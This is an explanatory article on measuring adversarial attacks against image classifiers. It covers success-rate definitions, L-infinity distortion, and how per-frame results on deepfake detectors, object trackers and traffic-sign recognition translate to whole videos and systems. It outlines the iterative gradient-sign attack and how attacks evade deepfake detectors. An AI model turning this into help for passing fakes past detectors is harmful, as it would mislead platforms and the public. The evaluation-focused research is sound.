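# Measuring Adversarial Attacks on Classifiers: Success Rate per Frame, L-infinity Distortion and the Accuracy Trade-off

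## What an attack evaluation measures

An adversarial attack on a classifier is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes the classifier assign the wrong label. In the best-known cases, someone changes the pixel values of a photograph too slightly for a person to notice, and a neural network that had labelled the photograph correctly now gets it wrong. Spam filters, malware scanners and speech recognition systems have the same weakness. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists attacks on spam filters from 2004 and on deep neural networks from 2013. It calls them evasion attacks, and they take place after training, when the model is in use.

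An attack evaluation measures how easily an adversary could fool a classifier. Published evaluations usually report the share of inputs on which the attack worked, the classifier's accuracy with and without the attack, and the average size of the change to the input. Papers do not all define these measures the same way, so the numbers mean little without their definitions.

### Logits and decisions

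A classifier takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. A grey-scale image is input as one brightness value per pixel, and a colour image as three, for red, green and blue. Image files usually store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Researchers often divide them by 255, so that black is 0 and white is 1.

The network turns the pixel values into one score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities, and the classifier picks the class with the highest probability. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write Z(x) for the logits of an input x, F(x) for the softmax output and C(x) for the resulting label, and many later papers use the same notation.

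Suppose a deepfake detector with two classes, Fake and Real, gives one video frame a logit of 2.0 for Fake and 0.5 for Real. Softmax turns these into 82% and 18%, so the label is Fake. The percentages depend only on the gap between the logits, so adding 10 to both would not change them. To change the label to Real, an attacker has to close the gap of 1.5 and put the Real logit ahead by any amount. Some attacks continue until the wrong class leads by a set amount, called the confidence margin (kappa).

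### Adversarial examples, distortion and epsilon

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the usual formal definition. An altered input x′ is an adversarial example if the model misclassifies it and its distance from the original x is at most some small number ε (epsilon). The limit lets one assume that the true class has stayed the same, so a new label must be a mistake. Without it, an attacker could replace a picture of a dog with a picture of a cat and call the new label an error. Carlini and colleagues add in a footnote that papers differ on whether the model must have classified the original correctly. This difference can change a success rate considerably.

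For images, the most common distance is the L-infinity norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. Here is an image of four grey pixels before and after an attack, on the 0 to 255 scale.

| Pixel | Original | Altered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 54 | +4 |
| 2 | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| 3 | 180 | 172 | −8 |
| 4 | 230 | 232 | +2 |

The largest change, ignoring its sign, is 8 levels, so the L-infinity distortion is 8/255, or about 0.031 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The distortion would still be 8/255 if the attacker had moved all four pixels by 8 levels. But the L0 norm, which counts the altered pixels, would rise from 3 to 4. The L2 norm, which is the straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), would rise from about 0.036 to 0.063.

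Even when the change to each pixel is capped, the changes can add up to a large shift in a classifier's output, because an image has so many pixels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed this in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* for a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If the model has n inputs and its weights have an average size of m, then moving every input by ε in the right direction shifts the output by ε × m × n, while the L-infinity distortion remains ε. A colour image of 200 by 200 pixels has 120,000 input values. With weights averaging 0.01 and an ε of 8/255, the score can move by almost 38, compared with a gap of 1.5 in the frame above. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for much the same thing to happen in them.

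Epsilon and distortion are easy to confuse because they use the same units. Epsilon, also called the perturbation budget, is the limit on distortion that the evaluator sets before the attack runs. Distortion is measured on the finished example. If the evaluator had allowed 16/255 on the four-pixel image, the measured distortion would still have been 8/255. If one paper reported that attack's budget and another reported its distortion, the attack would seem twice as subtle in the second paper. Common budgets such as 8/255 are largely conventions.

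### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model completely, including its architecture and parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and look at the outputs, or builds a substitute model, attacks that, and hopes the results carry over to the real target. Black-box attacks are harder when the attacker gets only the final label rather than the class probabilities. NIST uses "gray-box" for anything in between, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters.

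Few real attackers have white-box access, but evaluators use it because they want to know how the model performs against the worst adversary, and because a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge should also withstand one with less. Carlini and colleagues point out that withstanding a less informed attacker does not show that the model would withstand a fully informed one.

An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. With only two classes, these goals are the same for any input the model originally classified correctly, because only one wrong label exists. The direction of the error can still matter. Carlini and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where defenders may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless. Deepfake studies often make the same choice and attack only fake videos.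 Their success rates then don't measure how easily someone could get genuine footage classified as fake, which could matter just as much to a news desk checking a real recording.

### How attacks search

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) divides gradient-based attacks into two families. A fixed-budget attack tries to cause an error within a given epsilon, and researchers usually report its success rate at that epsilon. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, and researchers usually report the mean or median size of the perturbations it finds. Suppose that five images need perturbations of at least 1, 2, 4, 10 and 20 levels out of 255. A fixed-budget attack at 8/255 can succeed on three of them, a rate of 60%. A perfect minimum-norm attack would give a median of 4/255 and a mean of 7.4/255. None of these three figures can be calculated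 from the other two.

The discussion below relies on the iterative gradient-sign method, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) developed in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* from a one-step attack by Goodfellow and colleagues. The attacker first picks a loss, a number that falls as the classifier gets closer to giving the label the attacker wants. The gradient of the loss shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would reduce the loss. The method uses only the direction of each effect, not its strength, and moves every pixel value up or down by the same small step. It then clips the result, which means that any value more than epsilon from the original is moved back to that limit. The attack computes a new gradient from the altered image and repeats the process until the label changes or the allotted steps run out. With steps of 1/255 and an epsilon of 16/255, a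 pixel value that always moves in the same direction reaches the limit after 16 steps. Kurakin and colleagues warn that the attack may not succeed.

### Why an attack stands in for the worst case

An evaluator wants to know robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation within epsilon. For the four-pixel image, a computer could check every possibility. Each pixel can take 33 values within 16 levels of its original, which makes 33 to the fourth power, or about 1.2 million images. For the 200 by 200 colour image, the number of possible images has more than 180,000 digits, which is too many to check. Random sampling is of little use for finding a worst case. Carlini and colleagues contrast this with measuring average performance, for which a few hundred or a few thousand random samples give a good estimate.

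Researchers therefore test robustness by running an attack. If it causes an error within the perturbation budget, the classifier is not robust on that input. If it fails, a better attack might still succeed, so the accuracy that remains after an attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy. Similarly, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Frontiers* that the distance a minimum-norm attack returns can only match or exceed the true minimum. The alternative is to prove that no adversarial example exists within a given distance, which Carlini and Wagner describe as sound but much harder to do in practice.

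The figures that come out of all this have similar names, and it helps to fix what each one counts.

| Figure | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Correct labels | Inputs that nobody has attacked |
| Perturbed accuracy | Correct labels | Inputs that one particular attack produced |
| Robust accuracy | Inputs that no perturbation within epsilon can make the model get wrong | All inputs in the test |
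| Raw success rate | Inputs that end up with the label the attacker wanted, including any that had it already | All attacked inputs |
| Conditional success rate | Inputs that the model misclassifies after the attack | Inputs that it classified correctly before |

### A worked case: deepfake detectors in 2020

In *Adversarial Deepfakes*, Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2020) attacked deepfake detectors, which are classifiers meant to distinguish manipulated video from real footage. UC San Diego's *Deepfake Detectors can be Defeated, Computer Scientists Show for the First Time* reports that the team presented the work at the computer vision conference WACV in January 2021 and declined to release its code to keep hostile parties from using it.

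The main targets were two convolutional neural networks, XceptionNet and MesoNet. Both classify each frame alone. A face tracker finds the face, software crops and resizes it, and the network labels the crop Real or Fake. The attack alters the cropped face and puts it back into the frame, and then does the same for the next one. (The team also attacked a detector that takes in seven frames at once.)

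Hussain and colleagues took their videos from the test set of FaceForensics++, a collection of face manipulations. They used 70 fake videos from each of four methods: DeepFakes, Face2Face, FaceSwap and NeuralTextures. They report a total of 29,764 frames but don't make clear whether this covers one method's 70 videos, at about 425 frames each, or all 280, at about 106 each.

The white-box attack uses the iterative gradient-sign method with an epsilon of 16/255, a step of 1/255 and at most 100 steps. The loss is the Fake logit minus the Real logit, or zero if that difference is not positive. For the frame with a Fake logit of 2.0 and a Real logit of 0.5, the loss would start at 1.5. The attack stops at the first success, so it often takes fewer than 100 steps.

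The update formula in Hussain and colleagues' paper applies the epsilon limit of 16/255 to each step. Each step is only 1/255, so if someone reproduced the attack from the formula as written, the limit would have no effect and 100 steps could move a pixel by 100/255. Carlini and Wagner print the method in the same form, but Kurakin and colleagues, who introduced it, clip the total change from the original image. Hussain and colleagues also require the total change to stay below epsilon when they state the problem, so the formula is probably a slip in notation.

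Their black-box attacker cannot see inside the network, so it estimates the gradient from the probabilities the network returns. The attacker does, however, know the structure of the detection pipeline and the face tracker, which is closer to what NIST calls gray-box. For each level of access, the team also built a version of the attack meant to survive video compression.

The study reports three measures:

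- Success rate is the percentage of frames in the attacked videos that the detector labels Real. The team gives it once for uncompressed video and once for video saved as a series of JPEG images.
- Accuracy is the percentage of frames that the detector still labels Fake, reported for the compressed attacked videos.
- Mean distortion is the L-infinity distance between each attacked frame and its original, averaged over frames, on the scale from 0 to 1.

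The first is a raw success rate and the second a perturbed accuracy, in the terms of the table above. Every attacked frame is fake and the detector has only two labels, so on the same frames the two must add up to 100%, and either can be calculated from the other.

As a finding about detectors, the study is dated. How easily an adversary could fool XceptionNet in 2020 matters less than how poorly recent detectors perform even without an attack. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), which classes FaceForensics++ as a legacy dataset, tested nine recent detectors trained on it. The test used unattacked clips of people speaking in public, made by current video generators. The detectors' AUROC scores ranged from 44.0 to 69.7. AUROC is the chance, in percent, that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real video, so guessing gives 50.

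Recent papers still measure attacks in much the same way. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, 2026) still uses FaceForensics++ and includes Xception among its five detectors. Its main figure is the share of attacked images that the detector misclassifies, under an L-infinity budget of 9/255. *Robust and Calibrated Detection of Authentic Multimedia Content* (Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy before and after an attack at 8/255 for six newer detectors, with separate success rates for fake and real images. D3's accuracy, the highest of the six, fell from 83.9% to 1.75% on 2,000 images.

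## Counting successes: which inputs, which label, which baseline

An evaluator who counts every wrong label after an attack also counts inputs that the classifier already got wrong before it. To separate these from new errors, the evaluator can sort the inputs by whether the classifier was right before the attack and whether it was right afterwards. Here are invented results for 1,000 images.

| | Right after | Wrong after |
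|---|---|---|
| Right before | 200 (RR) | 600 (RW) |
| Wrong before | 20 (WR) | 180 (WW) |

All the usual measures of an untargeted attack come from these four counts and their total, N.

| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | (RR + RW) / N | 80% |
| Perturbed accuracy | (RR + WR) / N | 22% |
| Raw success rate | (RW + WW) / N | 78% |
| Conditional success rate | RW / (RR + RW) | 75% |
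| Drop in accuracy | (RW − WR) / N | 58 points |
| Relative drop in accuracy | (RW − WR) / (RR + RW) | 72.5% |

Researchers use the name "attack success rate" for both the raw and the conditional figure. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) divides by the images that the model classified correctly before the attack, which gives 75% here. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) divides by the whole dataset, which gives 78%. (Its printed formula tests the label of the original input instead of the altered one. This must be a slip, because the formula would then count only errors that the model made without any attack.) An attack that changes nothing has a raw rate of 20% on these images, which is the classifier's ordinary error rate, and a conditional rate of zero.

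Papers also differ on what makes an altered input adversarial. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, set out three definitions. The classifier's label for the altered input must differ from its label for the original ("prediction change"), the original's true label ("corrupted instance"), or the altered input's true label ("error region"). They note that the three nearly coincide when the classifier is accurate and the changes are small. They give different success rates when the classifier is right only 80% of the time. If the 1,000 images have two possible labels, prediction change counts the 600 that went from right to wrong and the 20 that went from wrong to right, or 62% in all, even though those 20 changes made the classifier more accurate. The other two definitions both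 give 78%, as long as the attack leaves the true labels unchanged.

### From success rate to robust accuracy

Robust accuracy covers every perturbation within epsilon, including no change at all, so anything the classifier gets wrong without an attack is out from the start. What remains is the share of inputs that it got right, multiplied by the share of those that withstand the attack:

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − conditional success rate)

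In the counts above, this is RR / N = (RR + RW) / N × RR / (RR + RW), or 80% × 25% = 20%. Like any estimate from an attack, it is an upper bound.

The identity fails if someone substitutes perturbed accuracy, which is 22% in the example. The extra 2 points are the 20 images that the classifier got wrong before the attack and right after it. This can happen when the evaluator attacks every input, including the misclassified ones. It is most likely when the attack alters images without using the model, because such changes can correct a wrong answer by chance.

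Zimmerli and colleagues measured the size of this effect in tests of 36 image classifiers under alterations such as geometric masks and image corruptions. For some alterations they had only the altered images, so they estimated the success rate from the relative drop in accuracy, using the clean accuracy on a similar dataset. To check this method, they compared the estimate with the true conditional rate on 19 attacks for which they had both versions of the images. Over the 684 comparisons, the estimate was 3.09 percentage points too low on average, with a standard deviation of 1.93, because the classifiers labeled some images correctly only after they were altered. According to the formulas, the shortfall should be WR / (RR + RW), which is 2.5 points in the invented example. A gradient attack that works directly against the true label should correct fewer images by accident, so its shortfall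 is probably smaller.

The simplest remedy is to attack only the inputs that the classifier gets right. An evaluator who attacks every input can instead record the classifier's label before and after each attack, and count an input as robust only if both labels are correct. Both factors in the identity must also come from the same inputs, or from fair samples of them. Multiplying the clean accuracy of a whole test set by the survival rate of a few hand-picked images does not give a valid estimate of robust accuracy.

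### The label the attacker wants

Suppose an attack tries to make a ten-class classifier label 100 images as trucks. None of the images shows a truck, and the classifier labels them all correctly before the attack. Afterwards it mislabels 90 of them, 60 as trucks. The untargeted success rate is 90%, the targeted success rate is 60% and accuracy is 10%. Accuracy and the targeted rate don't add up to 100% because the other 30 mislabeled images were given wrong labels other than "truck".

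The success rate also depends on the target class, since some classes are easier to reach than others. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest distinguishing the average over all pairs of original and target class from the hardest pair. They apply this distinction to distortion, but it is also needed for success rates, because a rate for randomly chosen targets can hide a pair for which the attack hardly ever works.

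Carlini and Farid (2020), in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, tested a detector that also names the generator behind a synthetic image. Attributing a ProGAN image to BigGAN, another generator, is an error, but it doesn't help someone who wants the image to pass as a photograph. They therefore counted a success only when the detector labeled the image "real". Even on this stricter count, their attack cut the detection rate for ProGAN images from 99% to 0%.

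They also attacked a second detector, changing pixel values by at most 1/255. They had to alter 1% of the pixels to get half of the fake images labelled real, but just under 7% to get half of the real images labelled fake. For this detector, a success rate measured on fakes would overstate how easily someone could discredit a genuine photograph.

### Frames the detector had already missed

Hussain and colleagues report a raw success rate over frames. Neekhara, Dolhansky and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Threats to DeepFake Detection*, count whole videos and say they exclude those the detector got wrong before the attack. They attack in both directions, with 100 fake and 100 real videos. Both papers use the term "success rate", but by its definition the second paper's rate is conditional on the detector having been right before the attack.

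The success rates in the second paper raise doubt about the exclusion. Neekhara and colleagues built attacks against each of four detectors and tested them on the other three. The two attacks tailored to each frame have 24 success rates between them, all multiples of half a percent, as one would expect if the denominator were 200. Either all four detectors classified all 200 videos correctly before the attacks, or the calculation included videos that some of them had misclassified. The detectors' accuracy on the unaltered videos would settle this, but the paper gives only their scores on a different test set.

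In the running example, the choice of denominator changes the success rate by about 5 points. Without an attack, MesoNet recognises 81.24% of the FaceSwap frames as fake and misses 18.76%. After the basic black-box attack on uncompressed video, it labels 77.55% of the frames Real. If the frames it had already missed stay missed, the attack accounts for 77.55 − 18.76 = 58.79 points. Dividing by 81.24 gives a conditional success rate of 72.4%.

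The conditional rate depends somewhat on the assumption about the missed frames. If all of them had switched to Fake, the rate would be 95.5%. But the attack pushes every frame towards Real, so there is little reason to expect many switches to Fake.

The same calculation for some other results in the paper shows when the correction matters. The last two rows are for the detector that takes seven frames at once.

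| Detector and attack | Missed before | Raw rate | Conditional rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MesoNet, FaceSwap, black-box, uncompressed | 18.76% | 77.55% | 72.4% |
| XceptionNet, FaceSwap, black-box, uncompressed | 3.21% | 96.77% | 96.7% |
| Seven-frame detector, black-box, compressed | 8.26% | 24.43% | 17.6% |
| Seven-frame detector, black-box built to survive compression, compressed | 8.26% | 51.02% | 46.6% |

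For XceptionNet the correction is negligible, because the detector rarely erred and the attack nearly always worked. For the weakest attack in the table, about a third of the apparent successes are errors the detector would have made anyway. Of the last two attacks, the version built to survive compression is 2.1 times as successful as the other by the raw rate and 2.6 times as successful by the conditional rate.

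All these conditional rates depend on the clean accuracy, which Hussain and colleagues did not measure themselves for MesoNet and XceptionNet. They took it from *FaceForensics++* (2019), the paper that introduced the dataset. The figure covers only fake frames, although they describe it in their caption as covering the entire test set. *FaceForensics++* lists MesoNet's accuracy on real frames in a separate column, at 82.19%. Averaging the four columns for fakes, then averaging the result equally with the figure for real frames, gives 83.10%, exactly the overall accuracy that the paper reports. The 72.4% is still an approximation, because the clean figure comes from 140 videos with 100 images from each, while Hussain and colleagues attacked 70 videos per method.

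The dataset paper also helps explain their total of 29,764 frames. It lists 59,640 FaceSwap frames in its test set, and half of that is 29,820. The total therefore almost certainly covers one method's 70 videos, not all 280.

Clean and attacked inputs should also go through the same processing. In *FaceForensics++*, a version of MesoNet for heavily compressed video recognised only 44.81% of the NeuralTextures frames. An attack that left those frames unchanged would have a raw success rate of 55%. Hussain and colleagues list the seven-frame detector's clean accuracy in the column for compressed video but describe it only as performance on unattacked videos, so it is unclear whether these went through the same compression.

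The raw rate is still the right one for a platform that wants to know how many fakes will get through, because it counts every miss, whatever the cause. Carlini and Farid point out that someone who needs a fake profile picture can keep uploading different ones until the detector misses one. If the detector catches 90% of fakes, this takes ten uploads on average and no adversarial attack. The conditional rate is better for judging what an attack added. If evaluators say which rate they are reporting and give clean accuracy on the same inputs, readers can work out the other rate, at least approximately.

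### Auditing a results table

Hussain and colleagues give both success rates and accuracies for compressed video. The two must add up to 100%, so the second column adds no evidence, but readers can use it to check for misprints.

In the table of results for the basic white-box attack, MesoNet's accuracy for Face2Face is printed as 4.70% but should almost certainly be 3.70%. The printed accuracy and the success rate of 96.30% add up to 101%, while every other pair in the table adds up to 100%. The success rate fits the average given for its column, but the accuracy does not. The table gives an average accuracy of 7.28% over the four datasets, and the printed values average 7.53%. Replacing 4.70% with 3.70% brings the average to 7.28%.

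The paper's text also disagrees with its tables in several places.

| Success rate | In the text | In the tables |
|---|---|---|
| White-box, uncompressed, both detectors | 99.05% | 99.00% (mean of 99.85% and 98.15%) |
| White-box built to survive compression, compressed, XceptionNet | 98.07% | 98.23% |
| The same attack, MesoNet | 99.83% | 99.50% |
| Black-box, uncompressed, XceptionNet | 97.04% | 94.73% |
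| The same attack, MesoNet | 86.70% | 85.92% |

The tables are more reliable than the text, because the rates for the four datasets average to the totals printed beneath them. The figures in the text may be left over from an earlier draft. The two sets of figures differ by at most 2.31 points, which is too little to change the paper's conclusions but enough to matter to someone comparing a new attack with this one.

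Those totals, in a row labelled "All", give each dataset equal weight. XceptionNet's total for the basic black-box attack on compressed video is 63.69%, the mean of 55.64%, 81.40%, 23.50% and 94.23%. The datasets have different numbers of frames, but weighting them by the frame counts in *FaceForensics++* would raise the total only to about 64.2%. The spread between datasets is a bigger concern, because the attack fooled the detector on nearly all the NeuralTextures frames but fewer than a quarter of the FaceSwap frames, and the total is far from both rates.

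### Detectors that output a score

Many detectors return a score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which an image counts as fake. Moving the threshold changes an attack's success rate even if the images and the model stay the same. Here are invented scores for four real images and four fakes.

| Images | Scores |
|---|---|
| Real | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.60 |
| Fake, before the attack | 0.55, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 |
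| Fake, after the attack | 0.25, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the detector catches all four fakes before the attack and none afterwards, so the attack has a success rate of 100%. With a threshold of 0.33, it still catches three of them afterwards, so the success rate is 25%. At both thresholds, the detector wrongly flags the same share of real images, one in four. At a threshold of 0.22, it would catch every attacked fake but wrongly flag half of the real images.

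A success rate for such a detector should therefore be reported with the false-positive rate, the share of real images the detector flags as fake at the chosen threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of fakes it flags. A ROC curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the AUROC score described earlier, here on a scale from 0 to 1. In the invented example, a fake scores higher than a real image in 15 of the 16 pairs before the attack and in 11 afterwards, so the AUC falls from 0.94 to 0.69.

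Carlini and Farid reported much larger falls for a detector of synthetic images. With full access to the detector, they reduced its AUC from 0.95 to 0.0005 by changing each pixel value by at most 1/255. In a black-box test, they attacked their own substitute detector and passed the altered images to the original, reducing its AUC from 0.96 to 0.22.

An AUC below 0.5, the score for random guessing, means that the detector tends to score attacked fakes as more real than real photographs. At an AUC of 0.0005, a defender who knew that every fake had been attacked could reverse the ranking and separate fakes from real photographs almost perfectly. In practice, only some of the fakes would be attacked, and reversing the ranking would let the unattacked ones through.

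AUC is also easy to confuse with accuracy. *Nearly Solved?* (2024), a later paper on deepfake detection, reports that earlier attacks on image detectors reduced accuracy by about 70% to 99.9%. The upper figure matches the relative fall in AUC from 0.95 to 0.0005. It could be a drop in percentage points only if the detector's initial accuracy was at least 99.9%.

Because AUC covers every threshold, including ones that no operator would choose, Carlini and Farid also give results at a fixed false-positive rate of 5%. At that rate, an L2 distortion of 0.02 cut the true-positive rate to 50%, and a distortion of 0.1 cut it to 0.1%. A detector that flagged images at random with a 5% false-positive rate would catch only 5% of the fakes, so a true-positive rate of 50% is ten times chance, although Carlini and Farid call it "chance performance".

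They consider a false-positive rate of 5% high because few images in circulation are synthetic. If 100 out of 100,000 photographs were fake, that rate would produce about 5,000 false alarms. An operator who wanted fewer would raise the threshold, which would let more fakes pass, with or without an attack. An evaluator should therefore choose the threshold on unattacked images, at a false-positive rate an operator could accept, and keep it fixed when measuring the attack.

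## From frames to videos and whole systems

Systems that use classifiers rarely act on a single frame. A platform removes or keeps a whole video, and a car stops at a sign or drives past it. Hussain and colleagues wanted most of the frames in each attacked video to be classified as Real, but they report success rates per frame, not how many videos met that goal. That number depends on how the detector combines its frames and how the successes are spread across the videos.

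### Three ways to label a video

Suppose an attack has a 99% chance of fooling a detector on each frame of a 300-frame fake video, independently of the other frames. On average, the detector still labels three frames Fake. Whether the video passes as real depends on the rule for combining frame labels into a verdict on the whole video.

| Rule | The video counts as fake if | Chance that it passes as real |
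|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | At least half of the frames are labelled Fake | Almost 100% |
| Average score | The mean probability of Fake is above 0.5 | Almost 100%, with one exception |
| Any frame | At least one frame is labelled Fake | 4.9% |

The last figure is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times. The attack would need a per-frame success rate of 99.77% to have an even chance against this rule.

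The exception under the average rule is a video whose fooled frames only just pass. If their probability of Fake is 0.497 and the other three frames score 1, the mean is 0.502 and the detector flags the video. An attack that stops as soon as the label changes can leave scores like these. Neekhara and colleagues continued each attack until the wrong label had a probability above 0.99, which would lower the mean in this example to about 0.02.

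The rules differ in other ways at lower success rates. If the attack fools 60% of frames, again independently, a majority vote passes 99.97% of the videos, but if it fools 40%, the vote passes almost none. Averaging the frame scores can give the opposite result from a majority vote. If 60% of the frames score 0.4 and the rest score 0.9, the mean is 0.60, so the detector flags the video although most of its frames look real. If 40% score 0.01 and the rest score 0.7, the mean is 0.42, so the video passes although most of its frames look fake.

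Real evaluations use several of these rules. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025), a benchmark of deepfake detectors, takes ten frames per video. If any of them scores above 0.5, it averages only those frames. Otherwise it averages all ten. With a threshold of 0.5, this is equivalent to the any-frame rule, because an average of scores above 0.5 also exceeds 0.5. But with ten frames instead of 300, an attack that works on 99% of frames gets 90% of videos past the detector. The number of sampled frames can therefore matter as much as the rule.

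Under the any-frame rule, sampling more frames also increases false alarms. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of real frames would flag 9.6% of real videos if it checked ten independent frames per video, and 95% if it checked 300. This is a good reason to average the frame scores instead. *FakeI2V-Bench* (2026) compared six rules for applying image detectors to video: using a single random frame, or taking the average, maximum, minimum, median or variance of the frame scores. Combining frames raised the AUC of one detector, RINE, from 71.11% to 80.16%.

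Neekhara and colleagues count whole videos, but they say only that the detectors combine the scores of all or some frames. Without the exact rule, readers can't convert these rates into per-frame rates or compare them with those of Hussain and colleagues.

### When successes cluster

Frames from one video share a face, a background and a compression history, so an attack that fails on one frame is more likely to fail on the next. For example, an attack on 100 videos of 300 frames each might fail on 300 of the 30,000 frames. The per-frame success rate is 99% in every row below.

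| Where the 300 failures fall | Videos that pass a majority vote | Videos that pass the any-frame rule |
|---|---|---|
| Three in each video | 100 | 0 |
| At random | 100 | About 5 |
| All in one video | 99 | 99 |

When successes cluster in the same videos, the attacker does better against the any-frame rule but can do worse against a majority vote. At a per-frame success rate of 60% across 100 videos, randomly scattered successes would get nearly all the videos past a majority vote. If the attack instead fooled every frame in 60 videos and none in the other 40, only 60 would pass. As few as 20 would pass if it fooled every frame in 20 videos and exactly half the frames in the other 80.

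The same uncertainty affects the results of Hussain and colleagues. Their basic white-box attack on uncompressed video fooled XceptionNet on 99.85% of frames and MesoNet on 98.15%. With about 425 frames per video, if the attack failed independently on each frame, 53% of videos would get past XceptionNet under the any-frame rule, but only 0.04% would get past MesoNet. If the failures were all concentrated in a few videos, nearly all videos would get past either detector. The black-box attack on compressed FaceSwap videos fooled XceptionNet on 23.50% of frames, so anywhere from none to 47% of the videos could get past a majority vote. Per-video results would remove this uncertainty, and an evaluator who has the frame labels can calculate them without further experiments.

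### Detectors that read several frames at once

Averaging over frames ignores their order, so shuffling them would not change the result. *Beyond Frame-Level Accuracy* (2026) found that averaging made a detector's decisions more stable, but notes that it involves no reasoning about time. The paper tried to add such reasoning with a small recurrent network that read the frames in order, but the network learned to give every video the more common label.

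Sequence detectors look for inconsistencies between frames, such as flicker. Hussain and colleagues attacked one from the third-placed team in the DeepFake Detection Challenge, a public competition. It takes seven frames, spaced a fifteenth of a second apart, so each decision covers 0.4 seconds. When they tested it on the competition's 200 public validation fakes, it recognised 91.74% of the unattacked sequences.

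| Attack | Success, uncompressed | Success, compressed |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | 100.00% | 77.67% |
| White-box built to survive compression | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Black-box | 87.99% | 24.43% |
| Black-box built to survive compression | 88.21% | 51.02% |

The black-box attack lost far more to compression here than against the single-frame detectors, where its average success fell from 94.73% to 63.69% for XceptionNet and from 85.92% to 78.18% for MesoNet. The comparison can't establish that using several frames caused the difference, because the sequence detector also had a different architecture, training data and test videos. Its rates also describe short sequences, so a decision about the whole video still requires a rule for combining the sequence results.

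Shahriyar and Wright (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness of Sequence-based Deepfake Detector Models by Adversarial Perturbation*, attacked two detectors that extract features from each frame and pass them to an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries information forward through the video. With full access to the detectors, the stronger of two attacks fooled them on 99.72% and 98.83% of frames. When the attacker built the examples on one detector and tried them on the other, the best rates were 63.82% and 67.14%. The attack changed each frame without coordinating the changes across frames, so an attack designed for sequences could probably achieve higher rates.

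Their accuracies are harder to interpret. The paper reports 8.3% accuracy for the first detector under the attack with the 99.72% success rate. The two figures add up to 108%, which is impossible if both describe the same fake frames. The accuracy may include real videos or count whole videos, but this is unclear from the paper's definition.

### Object tracking

In a self-driving car, other software processes the classifier's output before the car acts. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks hid objects from the detector more than 70% of the time but had no effect once tracking, planning and control were included. *Dynamic Deception* (2026), which studied pedestrians carrying adversarial patches, reports several tests in which the model often detected a stop sign but the car did not stop.

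Tracking explains part of this gap. A tracker links detections of the same object across frames to estimate where it is going. To filter out errors, it starts following an object only after several detections and drops it only after a long run of misses. In *Fooling Detection Alone Is Not Enough*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2020) used a recommended setting of six detections to start and 60 misses to drop for video at 30 frames per second. An attack that only hides an object therefore has to work on 60 frames in a row.

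Jia and colleagues conclude that such an attack needs a success rate above 98%, which they derive from 59/60, or 98.3%. But an average rate cannot serve as a threshold here. If frames were independent, an attack with a 98.3% success rate would have only a 36% chance of fooling every frame in a given run of 60. An attack that fooled 60 consecutive frames out of 300, and no others, would make the tracker drop the object despite a success rate of 20%. The length of the longest run of fooled frames would be a better measure.

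They also tested an attack on the tracker itself, which shifts the object's apparent position so that the tracker follows a false path. It succeeded nearly 100% of the time when it controlled three consecutive frames, while an attack that only hid the object succeeded at most 25% of the time. A low per-frame success rate therefore does not guarantee that the system is safe, since three frames are only 5% of the 60 that hiding would require. The test was entirely digital and used only 20 clips, which the team selected by hand from 100.

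In *Adversarial Tracking*, Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that attacking the detector alone is enough to compromise tracking. They paired two detectors with four trackers in a driving simulator and attacked 300 consecutive frames on each of seven maps. Their main measure, HOTA, is the geometric mean of the accuracy of detecting objects and the accuracy of keeping their identities consistent over time. With the YOLOv3 detector, HOTA fell from 53–56% to 15–17%. With YOLOv4, it fell to 25–27%.

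The two studies differ mainly in what the attacker wants. Jia and colleagues' simpler attack tried to erase one object, which a tracker is designed to resist, while Wu and colleagues flooded the detector with false objects. Wu and colleagues also measured MOTA, which is 1 minus the ratio of errors to true objects. It fell as low as −772.60%, which means the tracker made almost nine errors for every real object. Some of the errors may not matter to a car, though. When Wu and colleagues used a single perturbation for all frames, most of the false objects were birds or chairs, which a system that tracks only vehicles would often discard. *PapMOT* (2025) found that other attacks on detectors damaged the boxes drawn around objects but barely affected the objects' identities across frames, so whether an attack looks successful can also depend on the tracking measure.

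### Traffic signs on four commercial cars

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the security conference NDSS in 2025, gives the most thorough comparison between per-frame success and how a finished product behaves. The researchers tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years that recognise signs and display them to the driver. One recognised only stop signs, two only speed limits, and one both, which gives five combinations of car and sign.

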